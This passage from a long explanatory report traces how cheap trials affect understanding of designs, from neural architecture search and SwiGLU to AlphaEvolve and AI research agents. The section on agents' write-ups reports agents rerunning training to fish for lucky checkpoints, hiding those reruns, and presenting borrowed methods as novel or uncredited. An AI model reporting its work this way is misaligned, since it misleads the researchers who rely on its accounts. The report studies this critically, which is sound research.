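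Engineers could still explain some of what AlexNet had learned. Its first layer detected edges and patches of colour, much like the hand-designed features. Deeper layers were harder to interpret. Removing any single middle layer raised the share of wrong first guesses by about two percentage points, which showed that the layers mattered but not what each one did.

During training, the program calculates for every weight which direction would reduce the error. This feedback makes the search efficient, but nobody can learn much from 60 million such calculations. A search can therefore get detailed feedback on every part of a design without giving people an explanation of how it works.

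Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, thought researchers should accept this. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods which use growing computing power well eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a problem, citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In his view, building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls. He also wrote that the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about them.

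The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that people had put a lot of knowledge into these networks. Image networks work well partly because people gave them convolutions, which apply the same small filter everywhere in a picture, so the network can recognize a cat wherever it appears. Sutton is right about the features, but people were still designing the architectures in 2012.

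### A program that designs networks

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, tried to automate that job too. Designing architectures, they wrote, still took a lot of expert knowledge and time. Their method, neural architecture search, worked like this:

1. A small network called the controller wrote out a design as a list of choices, such as the size and number of filters in each layer and which earlier layers to connect.
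2. The computer built this design and trained it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten categories.
3. It measured the network's accuracy on 5,000 photographs held back from training.
4. If the network did better than the recent average, the program made the controller more likely to repeat those choices. If it did worse, the program made them less likely.

The search trained 12,800 networks, with 800 graphics processors (GPUs) working at once. Zoph's next paper gives the duration as 28 days, which makes 22,400 GPU-days, or about 42 hours of one GPU's time per network. (The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) gives two weeks, which would halve these figures.)

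In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition*, Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues (2017) searched only for a small module, called a cell, to save time. They stacked copies of it to make a full network. A cell contains five blocks. For each block, the controller picks two earlier outputs, an operation to apply to each, and a way to combine the results. People chose the 13 possible operations, all already common in image networks, and decided how to stack the cells. This search produced NASNet. In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the controller with an evolutionary program. It altered good cells at random and removed the oldest ones from the population, so a network that had scored well by luck couldn't stay for long. They called the result AmoebaNet.

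The diagram of the best NASNet cell fits on half a page. The cell has more branches than most people would draw, and half of its ten operations are separable convolutions, which take less computation than ordinary ones. One of its five blocks averages the same input twice and adds the two identical results. This only doubles the average, and it is hard to see why an engineer would include it.

### Sharing the weights

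Early searches trained each network for hours, recorded one score and threw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, kept the weights instead. Their method, ENAS, has five steps:

1. Build one large network that contains every operation and connection the search allows, each with its own weights. Any candidate is then a path through this network.
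2. Let the controller choose a path, and train the weights on that path for one small batch of data. Then choose another path. If two candidates share an operation, the second one starts with the weights that the first one left.
3. After one pass through the training data, hold the weights fixed. Score many paths on data held back from training, and adjust the controller to favour the better ones.
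4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few hundred times.
5. Pick the best path, discard its weights and train it properly from scratch.

Testing a candidate now took moments of calculation instead of hours of training. But the score comes from weights borrowed from the large network, which have to suit many candidates at once. *Understanding Neural Architecture Search Techniques* (2019) points out that no single architecture can reach its best performance with shared weights. The large network is in effect a surrogate model, and it can rank the candidates wrongly.

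*DARTS* (Liu, Simonyan and Yang, 2018) replaced separate candidates with a single network in which each connection carries a blend of all eight possible operations. Each operation has an adjustable number α, and its share of the blend is e^α divided by the sum of e^α over all eight. If there were only three operations, with α values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares would be 67%, 24% and 9%. The training program adjusts the α values along with the weights, and at the end the researchers keep the operations with the largest shares.

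Liu and colleagues also retrained several earlier designs with their own training program, which allows a fairly direct comparison:

| Search | GPU-days | Error on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet-A | 2,000 | 2.83% |
| AmoebaNet-A | 3,150 | 3.12% |
| ENAS, best of eight runs | 4 | 2.91% |
| DARTS, best of four runs | 4 | 2.76% |
| Best of 24 random designs | 4 | 3.29% |

Within a year of NASNet, the GPU time needed for a search had fallen about 500-fold, or several thousandfold for a single run of ENAS. In October 2019, *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* reported a search that used almost 10,000 times less GPU time than NASNet's. These ratios are rough because the GPUs differed. The shorter searches found designs about as good as the longer ones did, and a student with one graphics card could now run such a search.

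### Random designs did nearly as well

Many teams then published search methods, and two groups checked whether the methods worked. In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) trained many random designs briefly and continued only with the best. With about as much computing as DARTS used, they reached an error of 2.85% on CIFAR-10. The published figure for ENAS was 2.89%, a difference of four photographs out of 10,000. DARTS still did slightly better. Pham and colleagues had compared their cells with a single random pair, which is a very weak test. Li and Talwalkar also looked at 12 search papers from leading conferences and found that each left out something needed to reproduce it exactly, such as code or the random numbers used.

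Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, tested eight search methods on five image datasets. They compared the designs each method found with random designs from the same search space, trained in the same way. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the method's designs did worse than the average random design. On CIFAR-10, searching improved accuracy by at most 0.69 percentage points, while changing the training recipe could improve it by more than three.

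They also trained 214 random designs from the space that DARTS searches. Accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 97.6%. When they trained 32 designs twice with different random numbers, about a quarter of the pairs of designs changed places in the ranking. When candidates are this similar, a search will often pick one that scored highest by luck.

Search can still help, despite these results. Zoph's and Real's groups both found that their compute-intensive searches beat random search in the NASNet space. But in the spaces that most later papers used, people had already made the important decisions when they chose the operations and the way to stack the cells. When Yang and colleagues replaced the usual operations with deliberately poor ones, average accuracy fell by only 0.18 points.

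Architecture search therefore only weakly supports the second link in the claim, that cheap trials lead engineers to think less beforehand. Researchers stopped reasoning about individual connections but put a lot of expertise into the search space and the training recipe. Papers often credited the search program with the results of that expertise. Few included the ablations that would have shown which part was responsible, although ablations had come to require very little compute. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) asked researchers to compare every new method with random designs and random search, and noted that many papers avoided doing so.

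### How well people understood the winners

Engineers can read a searched architecture much more easily than they could read Thompson's evolved circuit or a pixelated radio chip, because it is a short list of familiar, well-understood operations. This helps them spot when a search has picked a bad design. *DARTS+* (2019) reports that DARTS failed on a harder set of images because the cell it chose was full of skip connections, which pass data along unchanged. The diagram of such a cell makes it clear that the cell does very little.

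When Zoph and Le removed all the skip connections from one of their networks, its error rose from 5.50% to 7.97%, but when they added every possible skip connection, it rose only to 5.56%. Changing several connections at random in the cells Pham and colleagues found raised the error by 2.1 percentage points. These tests show that the details matter, but not why. On the what-if test, the designers could calculate exactly how a changed network would process its data, but they had to train it to find out how accurate it would be. The same is true of most networks that people design.

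Real and colleagues looked for patterns in the surviving cells and found that far more branches led directly to the output than expected by chance. They then trained networks with different numbers of such branches and confirmed that more branches gave higher accuracy. The search produced a small piece of general knowledge because they examined the whole population instead of just the best cell.

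### A rule from thousands of cheap trials

Radosavovic, Kosaraju and colleagues (2020) made this kind of examination their main aim in *Designing Network Design Spaces*. They used trials that took little compute to find rules that would hold for many networks.

The researchers began with image networks built in four stages, each a row of identical blocks. Sixteen numbers described a network, including how many blocks each stage had and how wide they were, and about 10^18 combinations were possible. They picked 500 small networks at random and trained each one briefly, which took about as much computing in total as five full training runs of a standard network.

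They then tried a restriction, such as using the same setting in every stage, and trained another 500 networks. If the new batch was as good as the old one, they kept the restriction. After two such simplifications, they compared good and bad networks and noticed that the good ones got wider from stage to stage. Requiring this improved the whole batch, as did requiring the later stages to have more blocks.

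Finally, they plotted the widths of the 20 best networks. The individual networks varied, but on average the widths followed a straight line. The researchers turned this into a rule with three numbers, w₀, wₐ and m. For block j, counting from 0, the line gives

u = w₀ + wₐ × j

and the rule rounds u to one of the widths w₀, w₀m, w₀m² and so on, by rounding the exponent to a whole number. Take w₀ = 48, wₐ = 48, m = 2 and 11 blocks. The line runs from 48 to 528, and rounding gives one block of width 48, one of 96, three of 192 and six of 384.

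Networks that follow this rule are called RegNets. Only six numbers describe each one, and trying about 32 random RegNets is usually enough to find a good one. The rule still worked for larger networks, longer training and five stages instead of four. The researchers found that about 20 blocks was the best depth at every size they tried, although designers usually made larger networks deeper.

They compared RegNets with EfficientNet, a well-known family whose basic design came partly from a search, and trained both in the same way. EfficientNet was more accurate at small sizes, but at larger sizes RegNets were more accurate and up to five times faster. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) teaches the design principles behind RegNets.

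RegNet is good evidence against the simple version of the claim. The team used thousands of low-compute trials and ended up with a design that people can describe in a sentence and adjust without a new search. But they understood it in only one of the two senses, because they could predict which widths would work well but had no theory of why the widths should follow a straight line. The rule also describes only the architecture, not the millions of weights that each RegNet learns in training.

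### Which designs people used

Some designs found by automated search reached users. Many engineers adopted EfficientNet, and Google combined search with manual changes to make MobileNetV3, an image network for phones. A hand-adjusted version of AmoebaNet won a Stanford competition for the lowest training cost.

But people designed the most successful architecture of the period, the transformer, which eight researchers at Google published in 2017. It uses an operation called attention, which lets each word in a text draw information directly from other words, and nearly all large language models are based on it. A search can only combine the operations its designers include, however cheap its trials are. Attention wasn't among the 13 operations in the NASNet search, so that search could not have found the transformer.

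Google researchers later ran a search that started from the transformer and called the result the Evolved Transformer. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared it with the original transformer and many other variants under equal conditions. The Evolved Transformer was slightly worse than the original at predicting text (a loss of 1.890 against 1.865, where lower is better) and trained about 20% more slowly. Some variants that people had found by trial and error did better than both.

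### Trial and error by people

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, had proposed those variants. After each attention step, a transformer passes its data through a simple layer that multiplies the data x by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by another table. Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, tried layers that multiply x by two separate tables and then multiply the two results together, number by number. One version, SwiGLU, is

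(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV) W₂, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Here W, V and W₂ are tables of weights, and ⊗ is number-by-number multiplication. The first result acts as a gate that controls how much of the second gets through.

Shazeer compared eight kinds of layer. Each full run took about 22 hours on a cluster of Google's AI chips, based on the time he gives for one training step. SwiGLU lowered the loss from 1.677 to 1.636, and a similar layer, GEGLU, lowered it to 1.633. He offered no explanation and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

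It was a joke, but the gap in understanding was real. *Dependency-Aware Semi-Structured Sparsity of GLU Variants in Large Language Models* (2024) describes SwiGLU as the most widely used GLU variant in recent language models. In May 2026, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* still called the reasons for its success poorly understood, and looked for an answer in how such layers affect training. So a person running moderately cheap trials, without an automated search, produced a design that is now very common and whose success remains largely unexplained. Prajit Ramachandran, Zoph and Le had found one component of SwiGLU, the Swish function, through an automated search for useful functions in 2017, though other researchers had already proposed the same formula.

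### The alchemy debate

Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, complained about this way of working in December 2017, while accepting an award at the field's main conference. He said machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists made real discoveries in metalworking and glassmaking, he admitted, but they also believed they could turn lead into gold. Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for photo-sharing services but not for systems that affect health care and elections. He wanted more simple experiments and theorems to explain why methods work.

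One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a step that rescales the data between layers and makes networks much easier to train. Its inventors said it works by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. Rahimi said researchers repeated this explanation without good evidence.

Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, replied that the criticism was insulting and wrong. He noted that engineers had built telescopes before anyone had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also warned that researchers had neglected neural networks for more than a decade because the theory was weak, even though the networks worked.

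LeCun was right that inventions often come before the theory that explains them, as BASF's ammonia catalyst did. But his examples don't show that the theory always comes in time to be useful, and researchers may have less reason to look for an explanation if a better method replaces the old one every year.

In 2018 Shibani Santurkar, Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tested the original explanation for batch normalization by adding random noise after the normalization step, which made the layers' inputs unstable. The networks still trained well, so the explanation was probably wrong. The researchers proposed instead that the step makes the error change more smoothly as the weights change. Rahimi had asked for this kind of experiment, and it was practical because training a test network had become cheap.

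### Architecture search in 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly use architecture search to make language models more efficient to run. In a standard transformer, every new word draws on all the words before it, so long texts take a lot of computing and memory. Hybrid models replace most of the attention layers with operations that need less of both, and their designers have to decide which attention layers to keep.

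Many teams still choose a design by hand after a few comparisons. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear, both released in 2025, pair each full-attention layer with three layers that need less computation. Other teams automate the search, as Nvidia did for Jet-Nemotron in 2025. Nvidia started from a finished transformer and kept many of its weights fixed, so it did not have to train every candidate from scratch. It trained one large network in which each layer could use either full attention or a substitute that needs less computation, then searched for the best layers in which to keep full attention. The smaller of the two Jet-Nemotron models kept it in only two layers and generated text up to about 50 times faster than comparable models when working with very long texts.

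The researchers also learned from this search that only a few of the model's attention layers mattered much for any one task, and that the layers needed for looking up facts in a text differed from those needed for multiple-choice questions. Nobody had designed the original model to use different layers for different tasks.

Liquid AI, which makes small models for phones and laptops, searched for the mix of layers in its 2025 model LFM2 by measuring speed and memory use on real devices. The best design it found was simpler than many hybrids designed by people, with ten short-convolution blocks and six attention blocks. Adding more elaborate operations gave no overall benefit. Liquid AI kept this layout for LFM2.5 in January 2026.

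Language-model agents can now also propose and test architectures, so the search no longer needs a fixed list of operations. Engineers can read the layout produced by a search limited to familiar parts, but an agent that writes new code could produce either a simple idea or a design that is hard to follow.

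## AI agents that run their own research experiments

An AI agent is a language model that can write and run programs. Unlike an architecture search with a fixed list of parts, it can change any line of its working code. It can also read papers and review earlier results before choosing what to try next. Agents therefore make the study before a trial cheaper, as well as the trial itself. In the earlier toy calculation, study stayed worthwhile if its cost fell as fast as the cost of a trial.

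### Seven hundred changes in two days

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, published autoresearch, a small system in which an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model. It works in a loop:

1. The agent reads a text file that sets out the goal, what it must not change, and when to stop.
2. It edits the training code, which is only 630 lines long.
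3. The computer trains the model for five minutes and measures how well it predicts text.
4. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old code.
5. It returns to step 2 with the results so far.

Karpathy's agent tried about 700 changes in roughly two days and found 20 that helped. The same 20 changes made a larger model train 11% faster, as Kahn (2026) reported in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*. Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, ran the system overnight on his company's data and reported a 19% gain after 37 experiments.

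A loop like this will also keep some changes by luck. Suppose none of 700 changes has any effect and the scores vary at random. The first change has a one in two chance of beating the starting score, the second has a one in three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. These chances add up to about six, so the agent would report about six improvements that did nothing. Karpathy's agent found 20 improvements, and they also sped up a larger model, which useless changes would not have done, so most of them were probably real. Karpathy, quoted in *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, says they were real, he had not found them by hand, and their effects add up.

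Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, which companies had used for years. He replied that the older architecture searches were useless by comparison, because his agent can write arbitrary code and learn from previous experiments. The loop is similar, as the critics say, and it also resembles the one Thompson used to breed circuits. But Karpathy is right that his agent proposes changes differently. Thompson's program flipped bits at random, while a language model can give a reason for each edit in words that a person can check.

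An engineer could read 20 short edits in an afternoon and see from the log how much each one helped when the agent added it. The log doesn't show why an edit helped, and the trained model's weights are as hard to interpret as ever.

### A scheduling rule that engineers can read

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, keeps a population of programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a language model alters some of the better programs, and an evaluator, usually written by the user, scores the new versions. The user also writes a description of the problem and a simple program to start from. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) presented the system in *AlphaEvolve* as a tool for open scientific problems and critical computing infrastructure.

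AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while half of its processors are idle, it can't use them for new jobs, so a good rule has to balance memory and processor use. According to VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaEvolve*, Google tested candidate rules on a simulator, so a bad one wasted only computing time. By May 2025 the chosen rule had been running in the real data centres for over a year and had recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

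Google DeepMind (2025) described the rule as "simple yet remarkably effective". It also listed four operational advantages of readable code: interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment.

A made-up rule illustrates these advantages. It calculates what share of each machine's free processors and free memory a job would use, and picks the machine where the two shares are closest. On a machine with 8 processors and 64 gigabytes of memory free, a job that needs 4 processors and 8 gigabytes would use 50% of the processors and 12.5% of the memory. On one with 16 processors and 32 gigabytes free, it would use 25% of each, so the rule picks the second machine. An engineer can explain that choice, predict what will happen when Google buys machines with more memory, and find the line to change if something goes wrong. A neural network trained to make the same choices might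 save as much capacity, but when it put a job in the wrong place, engineers would have little to help them work out why.

This is a direct counterexample to the simple version of the claim. A search with cheap trials found a design for a very large system, and the company valued the design partly because people could understand it. Google DeepMind's description doesn't establish how well its engineers understand the design, but the what-if test would be easy to apply to a short, readable rule.

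From Flint's argument about tangled programs, we would expect a search over code to produce something much worse. The language model probably helps, because it learned from code that people wrote to be read, so it proposes only a tiny, unusually tidy fraction of possible programs. Starting from a simple program helps too. But a score that measures only performance doesn't reward short code, and a longer search could still produce a long program full of special cases.

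*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts used AlphaEvolve in mathematics, found that the experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Thompson also put most of his thought into the score. When trials were easy to run, people seem to have reasoned less about the design and more about how to measure it, so this evidence only partly supports the claim that such teams reason less.

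AlphaEvolve sped up a core calculation in Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their training time by 1%, according to Google Cloud. VentureBeat points out that AlphaEvolve's successes have come in areas with very reliable measurements. For example, engineers can easily check a program that does the same calculation faster by comparing its answers with the old program's.

In May 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) reported that AlphaEvolve had improved DeepConsensus, a model that corrects errors in DNA sequencing, reducing errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%. Because DeepConsensus is a learned model, scientists may be able to follow the change to its readable code without being able to say why the model corrects a particular error.

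### Agents that design neural networks

In July 2025, Chinese researchers announced a system called ASI-ARCH. Its agents designed new versions of linear attention, a substitute for the transformer's attention step that requires less computation. Its developers report that the agents ran 1,773 experiments and found 106 architectures that beat the best existing ones.

The 106 wins among 1,773 candidates are weak evidence by themselves that the agents found better designs. If every candidate were slightly worse than the design it had to beat, by about one and a half times the random variation between training runs, about 6% would still win by luck, which matches the share that won. Retraining the winners with different random numbers would show how many are better, and comparing them with randomly altered designs would show how much the agents' reasoning contributed. Critics of architecture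 search had asked for both tests in 2019. The list of winners also doesn't show which idea in each design matters.

Safdar and Saadeldin (2026), in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, followed a single agent for ten weeks as it tried to improve an image network. Attention normally compares different places in an image, but in this network it could compare only channels, the separate maps that record where each feature appears. The agent tested about 100 changes, one at a time, using 2,400 GPU-hours. Before each run, it had to write down what it was changing and why.

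The agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs used in the early architecture searches, from 69.7% to 96.6%. The first change it kept, a standard layer that most transformers already have, accounted for 21.4 of those 26.9 points. The rest came from many small adjustments, mostly taken from published work, and an engineer would recognise nearly every part of the final network.

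After almost every success, the agent also ran an ablation to test how much the new component contributed, though nobody had told it to. The results of such tests depend on when they are run. When the agent removed that standard layer from a later, much better network, accuracy fell by only about one point, which suggests that other parts of the network by then provided most of the layer's benefit.

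The agent was less careful about checking whether its gains were due to chance. The researchers had suggested repeating runs with different random numbers, but the agent never proposed this. One change it kept, the SwiGLU layer, gained only 0.12 percentage points, or 12 photographs out of 10,000.

Some of its findings reversed when the researchers moved it to a larger network and a set of photographs with 100 categories instead of ten. The table shows how much three training techniques changed accuracy, in percentage points.

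| Technique | Small network, 10 categories | Larger network, 100 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Blending pairs of training images (mixup) | −0.68 | +0.77 |
| Making the correct labels slightly less certain (label smoothing) | −0.13 | +0.30 |
| Switching off random parts of the network during training (drop-path) | −0.46 | +0.60 |

All three techniques help stop a network from memorising its training images, which is a greater risk when the network is larger and has fewer examples of each category. An engineer who understood this could have predicted that the techniques would become useful. The agent had learned which settings worked in one situation but not when they would stop working, and it kept them until the researchers told it to retune them.

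In the last phase, the agent moved to ImageNet and kept only two of its 18 changes. Accuracy rose from 77.65% to 77.91%, but the modified network had 20% more weights, so some or all of the gain may have come from its size. The researchers didn't think such a small difference justified another week of computing to see whether it would persist with longer training.

### What agents write about their results

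If agents' explanations of their own designs were reliable, they would ease the shortage of people to study winning designs.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment by the research group Epoch AI that gives reason for doubt. Epoch asked two agents, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a better way of training a language model after its initial training. It compared their results with a method from a recent paper that neither agent had seen. Each agent had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access.

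Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after adjusting for how much its method slowed training. It seems to have done this by copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that some reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned its reruns only in passing in its final write-up, and Sol left out its own.

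Both agents also described their methods in detail and presented them as new, though their own notes showed that the methods came from existing work. A short ablation would have shown that the methods did little. For someone trying to understand the design, such a write-up is worse than none, because it attributes a gain to a method that didn't produce it.

Newer models did better, though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have. They expect rapid progress, but higher scores alone won't make the write-ups honest.

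In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions with no single score to improve. They gave an agent, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8, the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to answer each one. It had $3,000 for calls to the model, plus computing time for experiments. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing them for a conference.

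The agents did all the programming without help, but the authors rejected both papers, giving them overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with ideas much like the authors' own, then dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. They also had AI tools review their drafts. The tools raised many of the objections the human experts later made, and the agents' own reviewer never accepted a paper in dozens of rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of running better experiments.

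The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. Two papers are also a small sample. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

Both original runs ended with less than half of the $3,000 spent and hours left, even though the instructions encouraged the agents to use what remained. This goes against the first step in the claim, that cheaper trials lead to more of them. The agents had the money and time for more experiments and more thought, but did not recognise that they needed them.

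Safdar and Saadeldin saw a similar gap between words and actions. Their agent repeatedly wrote that it should switch to a fundamentally different type of operation, then proposed another small variation on the current design.

A fixed record can make an agent's explanations more useful. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the agent fills in a card before each experiment with its prediction and the result that would prove it wrong, and can't edit either one afterwards. The team had earlier used a loop like Karpathy's to train a simulated four-legged robot to avoid obstacles, and found that the loop kept making small refinements to the current best design.

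The agents' results contradicted about three quarters of their hypotheses, and the agents recorded these failures instead of inventing new explanations. The researchers ran the system with and without a second component, a store of one researcher's preferences about what to study, and neither version drifted. They conclude that the cards and the rest of the fixed structure prevented the drift. That is plausible, but they compared the new system only with their earlier loop, which also differed in other ways. The cards also let researchers measure understanding over time, since an agent that is learning how its designs work should get more of its predictions right.

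### Separating the score that guides from the test that certifies

Most of these systems use the same score to decide what to try next and to report how good the result is. The reported score is unreliable because the winner's score tends to be too high, as with the radio shapes. A fresh test of the winner removes this error, but only if nobody uses the test to choose among designs. If a team runs the fresh test on 20 equally good designs and picks the best again, the reported score will be about 1.9 standard deviations too high.

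In *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose separating how an agent chooses its next experiment from how it judges the results, as software testers do in fuzzing. A fuzzer feeds a program millions of altered inputs to make it fail. Hardly any of them reveal a bug, so the fuzzer also records which parts of the code each input reaches and keeps altering the inputs that reach new parts. This record shows partial progress, but the fuzzer reports a bug only when a separate check detects one.

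In research, the signal that guides an agent might be whether an experiment ruled out an explanation or found the point where an effect disappears. The signal has to be easy to measure, related to real progress, and hard for the agent to inflate. The final test relies on evidence kept out of the search and reports only pass or fail, so the agent can't work towards a higher score. In a simulated world with a hidden physical law, an agent that tracked its progress this way found the law, while agents that only tried to improve their score did not. The signal would also leave a record of rejected explanations, and people could learn more about a design from that than from a list of scores.

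He and colleagues support the split with an analysis of agents in data-science competitions. The agents submitted whichever entry scored best on their own data. They would have won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often if they had submitted the entry that scored best on the hidden test. Part of this gap is also luck, because choosing the best of many entries on any test favours lucky ones.

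*Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents choose training examples, rewards or the order of lessons for a language model. The agents see scores from only one set of problems. The researchers test the final choice on other sets and keep those results from the agents. If anyone uses those results to guide a revision, the revised version needs a new test.

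In the main results, the agents' choices beat simple baselines on average on the hidden problems, but a better visible score didn't always mean a better hidden one. When the agents designed rewards for mathematics, one version raised the share of visible problems solved from 49.0% to 52.4%. On one hidden set, it solved 42.0%, compared with the baseline's 46.8%, though it did better on two harder hidden sets.

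The same system hides the hypothesis from the agent that analyses each experiment. That agent describes what happened, and another agent then compares the description with the prediction. This makes it harder to report a method as a success just because someone expected it to work. A human researcher then reviews the hidden results and decides whether to use the design.

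## What the cases share and where they differ

The nine cases are hard to compare, because the teams measured different things and several recorded no earlier price.

| Case | What became cheaper | Did people reason less beforehand? | Did they understand the winner at first? | Did anyone explain it later? | How did people check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel experiment | Nothing, since everyone had five trials | Not tested | Partly | Ordinary mechanics already explained it | Timed it on a track |
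| Programmable chips | Trying a changed design: minutes, against weeks and new masks for a custom chip | Yes, many teams checked little before the first prototype | Not tested | Not tested | Simulation and prototypes |
| Evolved circuit | Testing a circuit: five seconds and no human labour | Yes about the circuit, no about the score | No | Mostly, after about three years | Played it two tones, then changed the temperature and the chip |
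| Radio chips | Designing a shape: six minutes instead of 21 days | Yes, about the shapes | They knew the physics but had no short explanation | Not yet | Full simulation and a few manufactured chips |
| Drug chemistry | Making a compound: $1–10 instead of about $7,500 | At first, but theory returned in the choice of compounds | Often only partly | Sometimes, as with lenalidomide after its approval | Laboratory tests, then patients |
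| AI drug discovery | Testing compounds on cells, by an unknown factor | Yes, they needed no target | Well for REC-4881, less well for REC-994 | Yes for enterololin, in six months | Laboratory tests, animals, then patients |
| Materials | Finding a stable crystal by computer: about 1.25 slow calculations instead of at least 17 | The catalyst's makers had no theory to use, and A-Lab overlooked disorder | They knew the catalyst's recipe but not the reaction, and A-Lab misidentified some powders | Yes for the catalyst, after about 60 years | Ammonia yield for the catalyst, X-rays for the powders |
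| Architecture search | One search: 4 GPU-days instead of 2,000 | Yes about connections, no about the search space | They could read the layout but not say why it was accurate | Partly, through rules such as RegNet's | Accuracy on photographs kept out of training |
| AI research agents | Proposing and testing a change: about 700 in two days | Less about designs, more about scores | Google could read its scheduling rule, but agents' own accounts were often wrong | Sometimes, through ablations | Scores, simulators and human reviewers |

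### How far the cases support the claim

People run more trials when trials get cheaper, but they often keep much of the saving instead of spending it on more trials, as Pharmacopeia's chemists and many architecture researchers did. So a huge fall in the price of a trial doesn't necessarily lead to an equally huge increase in the number of trials.

The evidence that people reason less beforehand is weaker. The most direct measurement comes from the sliding-block puzzles, where people planned less when moves were easier. The habits of programmable-chip teams also suggest less planning. But in several cases people shifted their reasoning to other parts of the work: Thompson to his score, chemists to the choice of compounds, and architecture researchers to the list of permitted operations.

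The cases give least support to the idea that when people reason less beforehand, they understand the result less. The evolved circuit and the radio shapes fit this idea. RegNet and Google's scheduling rule don't, because engineers can read and adjust both even though they came out of large searches. SwiGLU doesn't fit either, because it came from only a few trials and is still largely unexplained.

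The evolved circuit and the radio shapes both came from a nearly unrestricted search, and Chenna's slower trials produced chips as puzzling as Princeton's. So what a search is allowed to try seems to matter more than how fast each trial runs, though such a free search is practical only when trials are fairly fast.

### What nobody has measured

None of the nine cases measured both the cost of a trial and people's understanding of the result across many teams. Thomke compared two costs without testing understanding, and the wheel experiments tested understanding without varying the cost. INFORMS reported in 1998 that Thomke expected mass screening and combinatorial chemistry to show similar benefits from good experimentation strategy. A follow-up study of those methods could also have tested the chemists' understanding.

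The wheel experiments have another limit. Högberg and colleagues point out that the participants in all three cities knew some physics from school, and suspect that the results apply more to educated Westerners than to early toolmakers. This matters less here because engineers are educated too.

Strange designs probably also get more attention than ordinary ones. Suppose one search in 20 produces a strange design, and a strange design is 20 times as likely to be written about. About half of the published accounts would then describe strange designs. Much of the folklore about evolved circuits comes from collections of surprising anecdotes, which leave out searches that only made a familiar design slightly better. Some bias runs the other way, since a company has little reason to announce that it doesn't understand its own product.

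If the price of a trial doesn't determine whether engineers understand the resulting design, other conditions might. Four seem worth testing against the cases: whether the score measures what matters in use, whether a reliable check exists that doesn't require understanding the design, whether the final trial stays expensive, and whether the search penalises complexity.

### Good scores and reliable checks

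How closely the tests matched real use separates the successes from the failures quite well. BASF's small reactors were a good test of its catalyst, which worked for decades. The tests for REC-994 and Thompson's circuit were much further from real use, and neither the drug nor the circuit did as well outside them.

The score doesn't predict which designs people will understand. The catalyst was hard to understand despite its good score, while A-Lab's powders were easy to explain despite a poor one. A good score is also easiest to recognise in hindsight. A drug company usually has to wait for results in patients to learn whether its test resembled the real use, although BASF could tell in advance.

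A reliable check may make opaque designs both more common and less harmful. Equivalence checkers let chip engineers use circuits with millions of gates they haven't read, and measuring instruments similarly let them use metal structures on a radio chip without understanding how they work. A-Lab's automatic X-ray analysis also needed no understanding, but it wasn't reliable. When a check is reliable, engineers have one less reason to seek an explanation, which they may need later to repair or adapt the design.

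### When the final trial stays expensive

A team that faces an expensive final trial wants to predict the result, and will use the cheapest method that can. For a drug, that can be a study of its mechanism, and for a chip it is usually simulation. The Princeton group's radio chips were expensive to manufacture, but the group could do without a short explanation because its simulations predicted the chips' behaviour well. Bosch had no such simulations when his steel reactors burst, so he had to find the cause.

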